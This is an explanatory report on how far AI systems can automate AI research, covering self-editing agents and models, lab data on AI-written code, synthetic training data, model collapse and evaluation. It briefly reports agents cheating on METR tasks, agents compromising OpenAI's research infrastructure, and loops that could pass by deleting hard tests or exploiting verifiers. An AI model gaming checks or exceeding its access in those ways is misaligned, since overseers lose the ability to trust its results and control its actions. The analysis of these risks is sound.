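The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. The real system uses tests instead of a proof. According to *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a coding agent edits its own code to produce a modified child, and the system keeps an archive of agents to branch from instead of a single line of descent. An agent that gets better at coding therefore also writes the next change, which was not true in AIDE²'s main run. The base model and the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents stay fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a later system, HyperAgents, that can also edit the procedure for making modifications.

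AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, rewrites programs that might solve a given problem, not its own code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that it keeps a population of these programs. A language model repeatedly alters the better ones, and an evaluator scores the results. The user usually supplies the evaluator, a description of the problem and a first program. Writing these can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If AlphaEvolve improves a program that a lab uses in training, its own base model may eventually benefit, but only after the lab trains a new one.

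In a third approach, the model changes its own weights. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes SelfWrite, a system in which a model with 27 billion weights edits them directly rather than leaving the changes to training software. The model answers 500 math problems four times each, compares its internal activity when it was right and when it was wrong, and writes a short program that makes a small change to its weights. Eight separate sessions each produce one candidate edit. The system tests all eight on another 500 problems, which the model never sees while writing edits, and keeps the best one if it helps. The edited model then writes the next round of edits.

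Over five rounds, SelfWrite accepted four edits, and accuracy on a separate set of test problems rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. The model answered each of the 500 problems four times, so the gain was 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. The third edit was accepted after a gain of only two correct answers. People supplied the editing tools, the limits on edit size, the problems and the rule for accepting edits. The model's instructions even included the idea behind a typical edit.

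Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, used a similar method and got a larger gain, 6.6 percentage points on 490 unseen problems. But each session started from the original weights, so no edited model wrote the next edit. The best edit simply raised one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, after which fewer answers ran past the length limit.

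| System | What goes into the next round | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE² | The best inner agent's code, with a record of earlier attempts | The outer agent, both base models, tasks, hidden tests and budgets |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An archive of agents, which modify themselves again | The base model, the tests, and the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents |
| AlphaEvolve | The better programs for the user's problem | The language models, problem description, evaluator and search method |
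| SelfWrite | The edited weights, with a record of earlier edits | The editing tools, size limits, hidden problems and acceptance rule |

### Is the new version a better improver?

A rising score does not show that a system is getting better at improving itself, because a fixed improver can keep raising the score for quite a while. To test for recursive gain, researchers have to compare the improvers themselves.

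Write G(u, a, k) for the grade that an improver u reaches after spending k rounds on agent a. All of these systems show G rising with k. Recursive gain requires something else:

G(u′, a, k) > G(u, a, k)

Here u′ is an improved version of u, and the starting agent, tasks, budget and base models are the same on both sides.

Srikanth and colleagues ran this comparison and called it the ignition test. They had two improvers work on the agent from step 47 for 50 rounds each. One was the human-tuned agent that had discovered it, and the other was the step-47 agent itself. Each improver got three runs. The average final grade was 0.782 for the human-tuned agent and 0.780 for the step-47 agent. The step-47 agent approached its final level after about 20 rounds, compared with about 40 for the human-tuned agent, which might mean it learns faster. The researchers call the result inconclusive because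 each improver had only three runs and the results were noisy, and they considered a decisive version too expensive.

Another reason for caution is that the tasks may have left little room for improvement. The main run ended at 0.778, close to the results of the other runs. If the tasks were near their ceiling, even a much better improver could not have scored much higher. The test did show that a discovered agent could take over the outer role with no obvious loss, so the loop no longer needs the human-tuned agent to keep running.

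The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to passing. *Darwin Godel Machine* reports that the full system beat a version in which the original agent made all the changes. This is the right sort of comparison, and the result favors the modified agents as improvers. But the comparison is with a simple first agent on coding benchmarks, and it gives little evidence about whether the gains continue from one generation to the next. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a page by the company behind the system, treats better coding as evidence of better self-improvement. That is plausible, since self-modification is a coding task, but an agent can get better at coding without getting better at improving itself. Some later systems choose parents by how well their descendants perform, rather than by the parents' own scores.

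Zhang and Li did not run the test on SelfWrite. It would require the original model and an edited one to write edits for the same starting weights. The gains on the hidden problems were 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 points, with no sign that the editor was improving. Even rising gains might have come from the longer record of past attempts that later editors could read, rather than from their weights. AlphaEvolve can't pass the test in its ordinary form, because nothing it learns changes the improver.

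So the evidence for recursive gain consists of one encouraging comparison and one that showed no difference. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey from November, likewise finds that in existing studies, progress on research tasks has not yet led to lasting gains in the ability to improve.

### Changing how a model learns

None of these systems redesigned the algorithm that trains its base model. That is a serious omission if the aim is to build successors, because a better training algorithm helps every model a lab trains afterwards, while the benefits of a better scaffold are limited to the agents that use it.

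*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can make such improvements. It used ten research projects, each with its own training method or other procedure for producing a model, such as combining several models into one. An agent had four hours on one powerful chip to improve a project's method. The researchers then ran the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with an evaluator the agent could not access. On their scale, 0.1 means matching the original method and 1.0 means a perfect result.

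The average score over 290 attempts was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. These scores look worse than they are because 1.0 is impossible on some tasks. A model that predicts text, for example, would have to be certain of every next word. Comparing the results with the original method is more informative. In 124 attempts, or 43%, the agent's code did worse than the code it started with.

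The researchers then had a language model classify what each submission changed. Of the 263 it could classify, 141 didn't change how the model learns, only things like the length of training, the learning rate or which saved version to keep. The other 122 changed what the model learned from or how it learned, for example by rewriting the objective or the rule for updating weights. These averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems made such changes more often, so the difference can't all be credited to the changes.

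Agents changed the learning algorithm much more often when they spent more effort on reasoning, from 8% of submissions at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest. The average score also roughly doubled, from 0.094 to 0.196. On one task, which trained a model by reinforcement learning, some agents reached a perfect score by replacing that method. They generated practice puzzles, worked out the best move at every step, and trained the model to imitate those moves.

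## Engineering work and the running of experiments

Engineering is closer to running without human inputs than any other input to a lab's software work. Engineers write the code that trains, tests and serves models. They also keep training runs going, which is a job in itself when a run uses thousands of chips for months, because hardware fails, software crashes, and idle chips still cost money. And they run experiments that somebody has already specified. If a researcher wants to compare two mixtures of training data on a small model, an engineer changes the code, reserves the chips, starts the runs, restarts any that fail and tabulates the results. Deciding that the two mixtures are worth comparing is a separate input, and AI supplies much less of it.

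In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes most progress in AI as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and scaling again. Very little of this requires brilliant ideas, and Clark concludes that AI can now automate "vast swatches, perhaps the entirety, of AI engineering". The labs' own figures are better evidence that AI can automate much of this work than that it can automate all of it.

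### Who writes the code

Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the lines of code merged into the company's codebase. By May 2026, its share was above 80%. The typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Together, these figures imply that an engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would now merge 800, and that up to 160 of those would not be Claude's, which is more than the engineer's whole output in 2024. Since engineers are presumably not writing code by hand any faster, Anthropic's attribution method probably misses some of Claude's lines, and the remainder probably includes code that other software generates automatically. The company acknowledges both problems, so 80% is probably an underestimate. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or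 more, counting scripts and experimental code.

By contrast, Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the extra code is also work nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this, but a lab without Claude would probably have left the errors unfixed.

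### How often the agents succeed

Anthropic also tracks how often its staff's Claude Code sessions succeed. Claude grades the sessions, counting one as a success if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, 76% of sessions succeeded in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier.

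The rise in Claude's success rate on open-ended engineering tasks is probably real, because staff have been correcting Claude and taking over from it less and less for a year. The 76% figure is harder to interpret. A session counts as a success even if its code causes trouble a month later. The sample also includes only tasks that people chose to give Claude, so Claude may not be able to do 76% of all open-ended engineering.

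OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how its researchers use agents, shows how much such rates depend on the definition of success. Success rates at OpenAI generally rose between January and July. But humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If those interventions were corrections, Anthropic's judge would have marked the same sessions as failures.

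### The flag that crashed the training jobs

Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the cluster, the group of connected machines running the jobs. Claude worked through the jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it found that an obscure debugging flag (an option engineers switch on to trace faults) triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days.

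| What the repair needed | Who or what supplied it |
|---|---|
| The decision to put an agent on the problem | The engineer |
| Access to the cluster | The engineer, under the company's rules |
| Possible causes, and a way to test them | Claude |
| A verdict on each possible cause | The jobs themselves, which crashed or kept running |
| A fix, and a check that it worked | Claude |

This is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, since Claude did nearly everything after a person started it. Yet neither of the engineer's contributions required an engineer's skill. An alarm could start an agent whenever jobs begin to crash, and the company could give that agent standing access. So for failures of this kind, the main thing missing is permission. But crashes are unusually easy to notice. A fault that lets the run continue but makes the model slightly worse is much harder to catch, because someone first has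 to suspect a run that looks normal.

OpenAI has unintentionally run something close to a test of removing human help with experiments. Several of its teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal help channel also fell, and as far as the company knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. Over the same period, agents' output on technical help and on monitoring runs grew notably. Experiments per researcher reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, although researchers also had more compute. Agents seem to have replaced much of the human help without slowing the experiments.

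### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives every new model the same miniature research project. The model receives code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Clark lists the average speedups:

| Date | Model | Speedup over the starting code |
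|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.9× |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30× |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 52× |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4× speedup. Claude did far better here than agents did in AI4AI-Bench, but those agents had to make a model learn better, which takes a long training run to measure, whereas timing code shows immediately whether it runs faster.

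Claude's 52× speedup on this task does not mean it could make a frontier model train 52 times faster. As Anthropic points out, the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and engineers have presumably already found the easy savings in the code for their largest runs. The human figure also measures only how long a person needs to reach a 4× speedup, so it doesn't show how much a person could achieve in a month. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all did the same task.

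OpenAI tests a wider range of jobs. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the company's July announcement of a family of models, includes an "RSI Index" (for recursive self-improvement) based on its own research tasks. Sol is the largest model in the family, and Terra is a cheaper one. NanoGPT is a small program for training language models, and PostTrainBench is a test in which an agent trains an existing model to do better on a benchmark.

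| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging research systems | 68.3% | 67.8% | 50.0% |
| Writing kernels | 61.1% | 49.2% | 29.3% |
| NanoGPT | 9.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 50.3% | 51.5% | 38.8% |
| RSI Index | 57.9% | 56.3% | 41.7% |

Sol beat GPT-5.5 on every test, so its 16.2-point gain on the index doesn't come from one lucky result. But Sol's index score of 57.9% doesn't mean it can do that share of the work of building its successor. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an explainer on a Chinese business and technology site, notes that OpenAI has not published the full tasks, their weights or the formula for combining them. Sol's four scores in the table average about 47%, so the index can't be their simple average.

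In September OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Reaching this goal shows that AI can do long tasks, but not that it can do them unsupervised. OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would also work under human supervision. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

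Beyond benchmark results, The Decoder reported that Sol had post-trained Luna, the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family, from a "fairly underspecified prompt". Post-training covers everything after pretraining, so one model carried out a whole stage of another's development. People still decided to do this and wrote the prompt.

The labs' formal risk assessments are more cautious. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all three models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, concluded that Sol does not enable fully automated AI R&D, according to R&D World. Google DeepMind likewise reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a model from the autumn, has not reached the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI R&D, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

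### Code review becomes the bottleneck

Before engineers merge a change, a colleague normally reads it for mistakes. This worked well while writing code took longer than reading it. If an engineer spent an hour a day on review in 2024, reading eight times as much code with the same care would now take the entire working day. Anthropic names human review as a new bottleneck. Lee Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google Cloud, reports that the bottleneck there has also shifted from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

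AI writes most of Google's new code, but people are still involved in most changes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated*, 2026). By November, Huxiu's survey of self-improving AI, *递归自我改进* (2026), put the share of production code at over 75%, but reported that only 11.9% of pull requests involved very little human interaction. A pull request is a proposed change of any size, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the second implies that people took a real part in about 88% of proposed changes. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless said in an interview that AI's help with designing, training and debugging its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent progress (The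 News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

The obvious remedy is to have AI review the code too. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. The company tested the reviewer on the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its public website, and found that it would have caught roughly a third of them.

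That is impressive, because some of the best engineers in the industry had missed every one of those bugs. But the automated reviewer would also have missed about two thirds of them. The test can't show whether Claude could replace human reviewers, because it included only bugs that people had missed. Anthropic would also need to test Claude on the bugs that people caught. Another problem is that Claude now writes most of the code, and a reviewer built on the same model may overlook the same mistakes as the author.

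Agents also sometimes cheat, which makes checking more important, because an engineer who accepts their work without looking may believe a job is done when it isn't. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. R&D World reports that the estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither number a robust measurement.

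### What people still do

Engineers now mostly set goals, redirect agents that go astray, approve changes and control access to the machines. The removal test clearly shows that hardly anyone needs to type code any more. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months.

It is harder to judge whether agents need people to redirect them. If people at OpenAI stopped stepping in, some of those four-to-eight-hour tasks would presumably fail, but an intervention doesn't prove that the agent would have failed without it. Some failures would only waste time and compute, because another agent could try again. In those cases, people are helping the system get more done. If every agent got stuck at the same point, people would be providing something the system can't yet produce itself. The published figures don't separate the two cases.

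The removal test has no result yet for human review. To get one, a lab would have to spend months merging code that no person had read and measure the damage. Google may be able to start such an experiment by comparing faults in the 11.9% of changes that people leave alone with faults in the rest, although the first group is probably simpler. Human control of access looks more clearly necessary for now. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions.

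People also step in when the agents can't fix something, but they may be losing the ability to. Another Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Engineers who no longer write the code, and can't read all of it, will find it harder to take over. A lab could therefore lose this human input before AI can replace it.

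## Training data

AI development uses two kinds of human data. One is text that people have already written, which a lab can copy once and use for every model it trains. The other is work that labs commission, such as writing problems and correcting answers, and they buy more of it for each new model. Of the two, only the commissioned work is a continuing human input. AI now does a good deal of that work, mostly in subjects where a program can check the answer, but labs' spending on people is still rising.

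### The inherited library

Labs will have used nearly all good public human text by some point between 2026 and 2032, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese newspaper, reported in October 2026. Text can be reused, so if everyone stopped writing tomorrow, the next model could still learn grammar, chemistry and programming from existing text. But the lab couldn't get ten times as much text for a model that needed it, which is a failure of quantitative closure. The model would also know nothing of later events unless software collected the news in some other way.

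Collecting more human-written training text from the web is getting harder. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) points out that AI text is saturating the internet and that nobody can reliably tell it from human text, so any new collection will contain AI text.

Owners of text have also started charging AI labs to use it. According to reports listed by Prism Agenda, a Korean blog, Google pays Reddit $60 million a year and OpenAI pays News Corp up to $250 million over five years. These payments mostly buy permission to use writing that people would have produced anyway, so they are weak evidence that labs need people to write more.

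### Replacing people, one kind of data at a time

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) defines synthetic data as anything an automated process produces, whether text, a score or a checker's verdict. By that definition, AI can already supply part of every kind of data a lab uses.

| Kind of data | How AI replaces people | What people still supply |
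|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | A model writes new text or rewrites old text | The original library |
| Demonstrations (examples of good answers) | A model answers many times, and software keeps the answers that pass a check | The problems and the check |
| Preference judgments (which of two answers is better) | A model judges by written principles | The principles |
| Expert-written problems | A model writes problems, and a program works out the answers | Problems in fields where no program can do this |
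| Reinforcement learning environments | Agents write the simulated software, the tasks and the tests | The choice of which work to imitate |
| Traces of real use | Agents record their own work | Evidence of what users want |

The basic method for generating demonstrations dates from 2022, when a system called STaR had a model write out its reasoning on a set of problems, trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. People still wrote the problems and the answer key, and some of the attempts it kept were lucky guesses with bad reasoning. A newer method, on-policy self-distillation, uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given extra information, such as a worked solution, and the student, which doesn't have that information, is trained to match the teacher's word choices. Chen and colleagues call this the most closed training loop in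 routine use. It can go wrong when the student mostly picks up the teacher's style, which is shorter and more direct because the teacher has seen the solution.

Preference judgments used to come from people comparing pairs of answers. With AI feedback, a model makes the comparison using a fixed set of principles, sometimes called a constitution. In self-rewarding systems, the model that wrote the answers also judges them, so training can reinforce the mistakes the model is most confident about.

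For mathematics and code, labs can often train models without human demonstrations or judgments, because a program can verify the answers during reinforcement learning. According to *LongZero* (2026), this is now the standard way to train models to reason. People only need to supply problems with checkable answers.

A reinforcement learning environment extends this to longer jobs. It might be a copy of an online shop, with a task such as refunding an order and a script that checks whether the refund went through. Chen and colleagues describe systems that turn records of a coding agent's work into practice tasks aimed at its weaknesses. Labs also still buy environments from outside firms. Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* that Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data, bought the start-up Deeptune in July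 2026 to build such environments.

Records of real user behavior are the hardest training data to synthesize. An agent can record how it finished a job, but not what customers would have asked for or where they would have given up. Huxiu reports that in China, one record of real user behavior sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a record of complex work across several programs can sell for about 10,000 yuan.

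No frontier lab publishes how much of its data comes from each source. The research literature shows that all of these methods exist and that several are routine, but it can't show how much human work they have displaced.

### Tasks that a model sets for itself

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the human problems as well. One model both sets and solves programming puzzles. In the simplest type, a round goes like this:

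1. The model sees a few of its earlier puzzles and writes a different one, consisting of a short program and an input.
2. Python runs the program. If it runs without an error, its output becomes the answer key.
3. The model, now acting as solver, reads the program and input and predicts the output.
4. Python checks the prediction.
5. The training software updates the model, rewarding it for solving puzzles and for setting useful ones.

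If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the reward for setting the puzzle is:

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 otherwise

A puzzle scores zero if the solver always or never gets it right. A puzzle solved in one attempt out of eight scores 0.875, so the formula favors puzzles that the solver can only just manage.

A coding model with 7 billion weights gained an average of 15.2 points on mathematics benchmarks after Absolute Zero training, although it practiced only on code. The system also beat earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples, by an average of 1.8 points across mathematics and code. Larger models had larger overall gains, at 5.7 points for 3 billion weights, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion. This suggests that the practice partly draws out abilities already present after pretraining. If so, the "zero" in the name does not count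 the text used in pretraining. *MetaRSI / RSI2* recommends judging any such result by two numbers, what the loop amplified and what it imported. Absolute Zero started with two imports, a pretrained model and a Python interpreter.

R-Zero, a similar system, works without the interpreter. One copy of a model writes questions and another answers them, and the question writer is rewarded most when the solver succeeds about half the time. The solver's most common answer is treated as correct. Huxiu reports that a 4-billion-parameter model gained 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning. After a few rounds, however, the answers treated as correct became less reliable, and the model's performance declined too.

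Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested what keeps such loops stable. They used puzzles like those in Absolute Zero and varied how the solver earned its reward and whether a filter screened the puzzles. The filter admitted a puzzle only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. The model's accuracy before training was about 0.14.

| Filter | What the solver's reward depended on | Accuracy after training |
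|---|---|---|
| On | Matching Python's output | 0.71 |
| On | Agreeing with its own other attempts | 0.67 |
| Off | Matching Python's output | 0.002 to 0.006 |
| Off | Agreeing with its own other attempts | 0.002 to 0.007 |

With the filter on, a solver trained without the correct answers did nearly as well as one trained with them. When the filter was removed, the pool filled up with programs whose output changed from run to run, so even correct answers didn't help. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

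A lab that watched only test scores would also have noticed the damage late. When Pu and colleagues let in 5% of the puzzles that should have failed, the gap between the solver's agreement with itself and its actual accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate tests held up until a much larger share of those puzzles got through.

Even the stable runs eventually stopped improving because the model ran out of new kinds of puzzles to create. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that output becomes less varied during Absolute Zero's training. These loops can generate the right kind of data, but so far not an unlimited amount.

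Documents are one way to get more variety. In *SCOPE* (2026), the model that sets a task and the model that grades it both read a document that the solver can't see, and the solver has to search for what it needs. This extends self-play to open-ended questions that no program could grade. The new information comes from existing documents, so nobody has to write anything for the purpose.

### Model collapse

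Model collapse is the decline in quality that can occur when each model trains on the previous model's output. The best-known result, published by Shumailov and colleagues in *Nature* in 2024, is that language models trained this way first lose rare cases and then degenerate.

A much simpler "model" shows how this happens. Suppose some quantity has a variance of 100 in the real population. The first model consists of the mean and variance of ten real measurements. It then generates ten artificial measurements from a bell curve with that mean and variance, and the second model is fitted to those alone. Ten values usually miss the extremes, and their average squared distance from their own mean is, on average, only nine tenths of the true variance. With n measurements per generation, the expected variance after t generations is:

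V = 100 × (1 − 1/n)^t

Sampling alone causes the loss. The usual statistical correction, dividing by nine instead of ten, keeps the average variance across many experiments at 100, but the variance still shrinks toward zero in nearly every experiment. Larger samples only slow the loss. With 1,000 measurements per generation, the expected variance is still 95 after 50 generations.

If each new model is fitted to the original ten measurements plus all the artificial ones so far, generation t loses only a fraction 1/(nt²) of the variance, and the losses soon become negligible.

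| Generation | Expected variance if new data replace old | Expected variance if all data are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 5 | 59.0 | 85.9 |
| 10 | 34.9 | 85.2 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 84.8 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 84.5 |

The last column never falls below 84.3. Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this reply to the *Nature* result in 2024, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) also reports that replacing data and accumulating them can have sharply different effects. People took the ten real measurements only once, and these still prevent the collapse at generation 50, when they are 2% of the pool. This matters for closure because the process in this example needs no new human data after the initial seed.

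Later work has complicated the reply. *Screening Collapse* cites a 2025 proof that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the output of diffusion models, which generate images, still drifted when a tenth of each round's data was fresh and real. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, report that even a small share of synthetic data can harm a model, and that larger models can be harmed more.

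Some new results also suggest that collapse can be avoided. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data fully replace real data, but argues that this no longer holds if even 1% real data is kept. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) lists cases in which researchers avoided collapse completely, and some in which synthetic data improved the model. A 2025 proof cited in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) shows that collapse doesn't occur if the model verifies its own samples.

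These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differ in how much real data they keep and whether they remove bad samples. A lab can keep its old data and discard output that fails a check, so the pure replacement experiment is a poor guide to practice. But nobody knows how little outside information is enough, and Chen and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### Does the outside information have to come from people?

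Li and colleagues give the general argument that a sealed loop degrades. Let X be the truth about some task and Z_t the model after round t. I(X; Z_t) measures how much information the model contains about the truth. If the next model learns only from this model's output, a theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t)

Processing data can't add information about where the data came from. A model trained repeatedly on its own output can at best preserve the information it has, and in practice it loses a little each round. Li and colleagues saw this when they repeatedly trained a model on its own judgments of other models' answers. The answers never changed, but the model became stricter every round until it rejected nearly all of them.

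If an outside signal S also affects training, the limit becomes:

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t)

The last term is the information about the truth that the signal contains and the model doesn't. The model can improve as long as this term is above zero. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which gains shrink from round to round in a closed loop and return when external data are added.

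The theorem is sound, but it doesn't show that people have to keep supplying data. The signal has to come from outside the *model*, and a Python interpreter meets that requirement. People wrote the interpreter once and it can check any number of programs, so it is a seed. Information also isn't the same as skill. The rules of Go fit on a page and in principle determine the best move in every position, yet nobody can play well just by reading them. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned to play by computation, starting from the rules without any human games. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that closed loops degrade, but accepts that this doesn't apply to self-play, because the rules and the end of the game are fixed from outside.

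Proof checkers do the same for mathematics. A model can indefinitely generate conjectures and try to prove them, and the checker will reject every invalid proof. *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?* (2026) cites a proof that, in a simplified model of this process, growth is exponential as long as the training error stays below a threshold.

However, a reliable checker doesn't guarantee steady progress. Chen and colleagues describe training runs on code in which real tests determined the reward, but the success rate climbed and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, because of instability in the training process itself.

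### The market for human-made data

Most professional work has no equivalent of a proof checker. According to an October 2026 feature on the Chinese news site ifeng, software can test whether code runs but not whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is any good. AI companies have therefore paid billions of dollars to have professionals write down what makes work good. One of them, Katya, had lost her job in content marketing to AI. She joined several hundred people working for Mercor, who wrote questions that users might ask, then ideal answers, then detailed checklists for grading answers. Each task took hours. Her next project was rating real conversations between users and a chatbot.

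Spending on human-made training data is rising. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build AI models. The Information first reported these figures, which appear in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). By June, revenue was running at $2 billion a year, and Mercor expected $2.8 billion by December. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) put each major lab's spending on human-made data at roughly $1 billion a year.

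The best-paid work now goes to specialists. Lu puts entry-level labeling at $15 an hour, while recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). One would expect this gap if AI had taken over the easier judgments and left the difficult ones to people.

Only part of this money reaches people. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be some $400 million for the half-year. But it expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as these payments, to rise from 33% in the second quarter to 56% by 2030. Other vendors use a little human work to produce a lot of data. One is Snorkel AI, whose revenue grew 18-fold in a year. Science and Technology Daily describes a project by Snorkel and a New York cancer center in which experts wrote eight rules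 for classifying patient records and labeled 3,200 records to test them. Software applied the rules to the remaining records, and the resulting model was 93% accurate.

In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models improve. He was announcing $750 million in new investment, which gave him a reason to think so. Higher spending could equally mean that labs are buying reusable checklists of standards for one profession after another. If all the experts stopped work, training in code and mathematics would continue. Training in law or medicine could continue on the existing checklists until models satisfied them, and would then need either new experts or an AI that could write better checklists.

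Some labs already test the data they buy by training models with and without each vendor's data, and they permanently drop vendors whose data make no difference. They do this in response to orders like one Huxiu describes in China, worth 5 million yuan, which passed through so many subcontractors that the people doing the work earned 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. About 5% of such a delivery might be careful labeling and the rest filler, some of it synthetic.

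## Evaluation: deciding whether the new model is better

To find out whether a vendor's data makes any difference, a lab has to judge which of two models is better. It makes the same judgment whenever it changes a training method, rewrites a scaffold or finishes a new model. Most proposed changes don't help. In AIDE²'s main run, 92 of 99 rewrites failed to replace the best agent so far, and without a verifier to reject them, the loop would have built on the failed ones. Chen and colleagues describe every such loop as a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment".

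It is hard to make the verifier part of the system it judges. If a loop can edit both an agent and its tests, it can raise the pass rate by deleting hard tests, which is easier than improving the agent. *MetaRSI / RSI2* therefore treats it as a law of self-improvement that a score is only meaningful if there are parts of the evaluation the system can't rewrite. Preventing the system from editing the verifier helps, but the system can still learn to exploit it. Chen and colleagues cite a study of this problem by Gao and colleagues, which used reward models, models that learn to predict how good people will find an answer. As training pushes the predicted score higher, true quality rises for a while and then falls. So a fixed verifier becomes less useful the longer a loop trains against it.

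### Which signals to trust

Chen and colleagues rank the available signals by reliability. The table lists them from most to least reliable, with an example from AI development for each.

| Signal | A task it can judge | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A formal checker, such as a proof checker | Whether a faster kernel always gives the same result as the old one | Whether the engineers stated the right requirement |
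| Execution, such as a test suite or benchmark | Whether rewritten training code runs faster and still passes its tests | Faults that no test covers |
| A learned judge, such as a reward model | Which of two chat answers is more helpful | Whatever the judge doesn't understand |
| The model's own confidence or consistency | Which of its answers to train on when there is no answer key | Mistakes it makes confidently |

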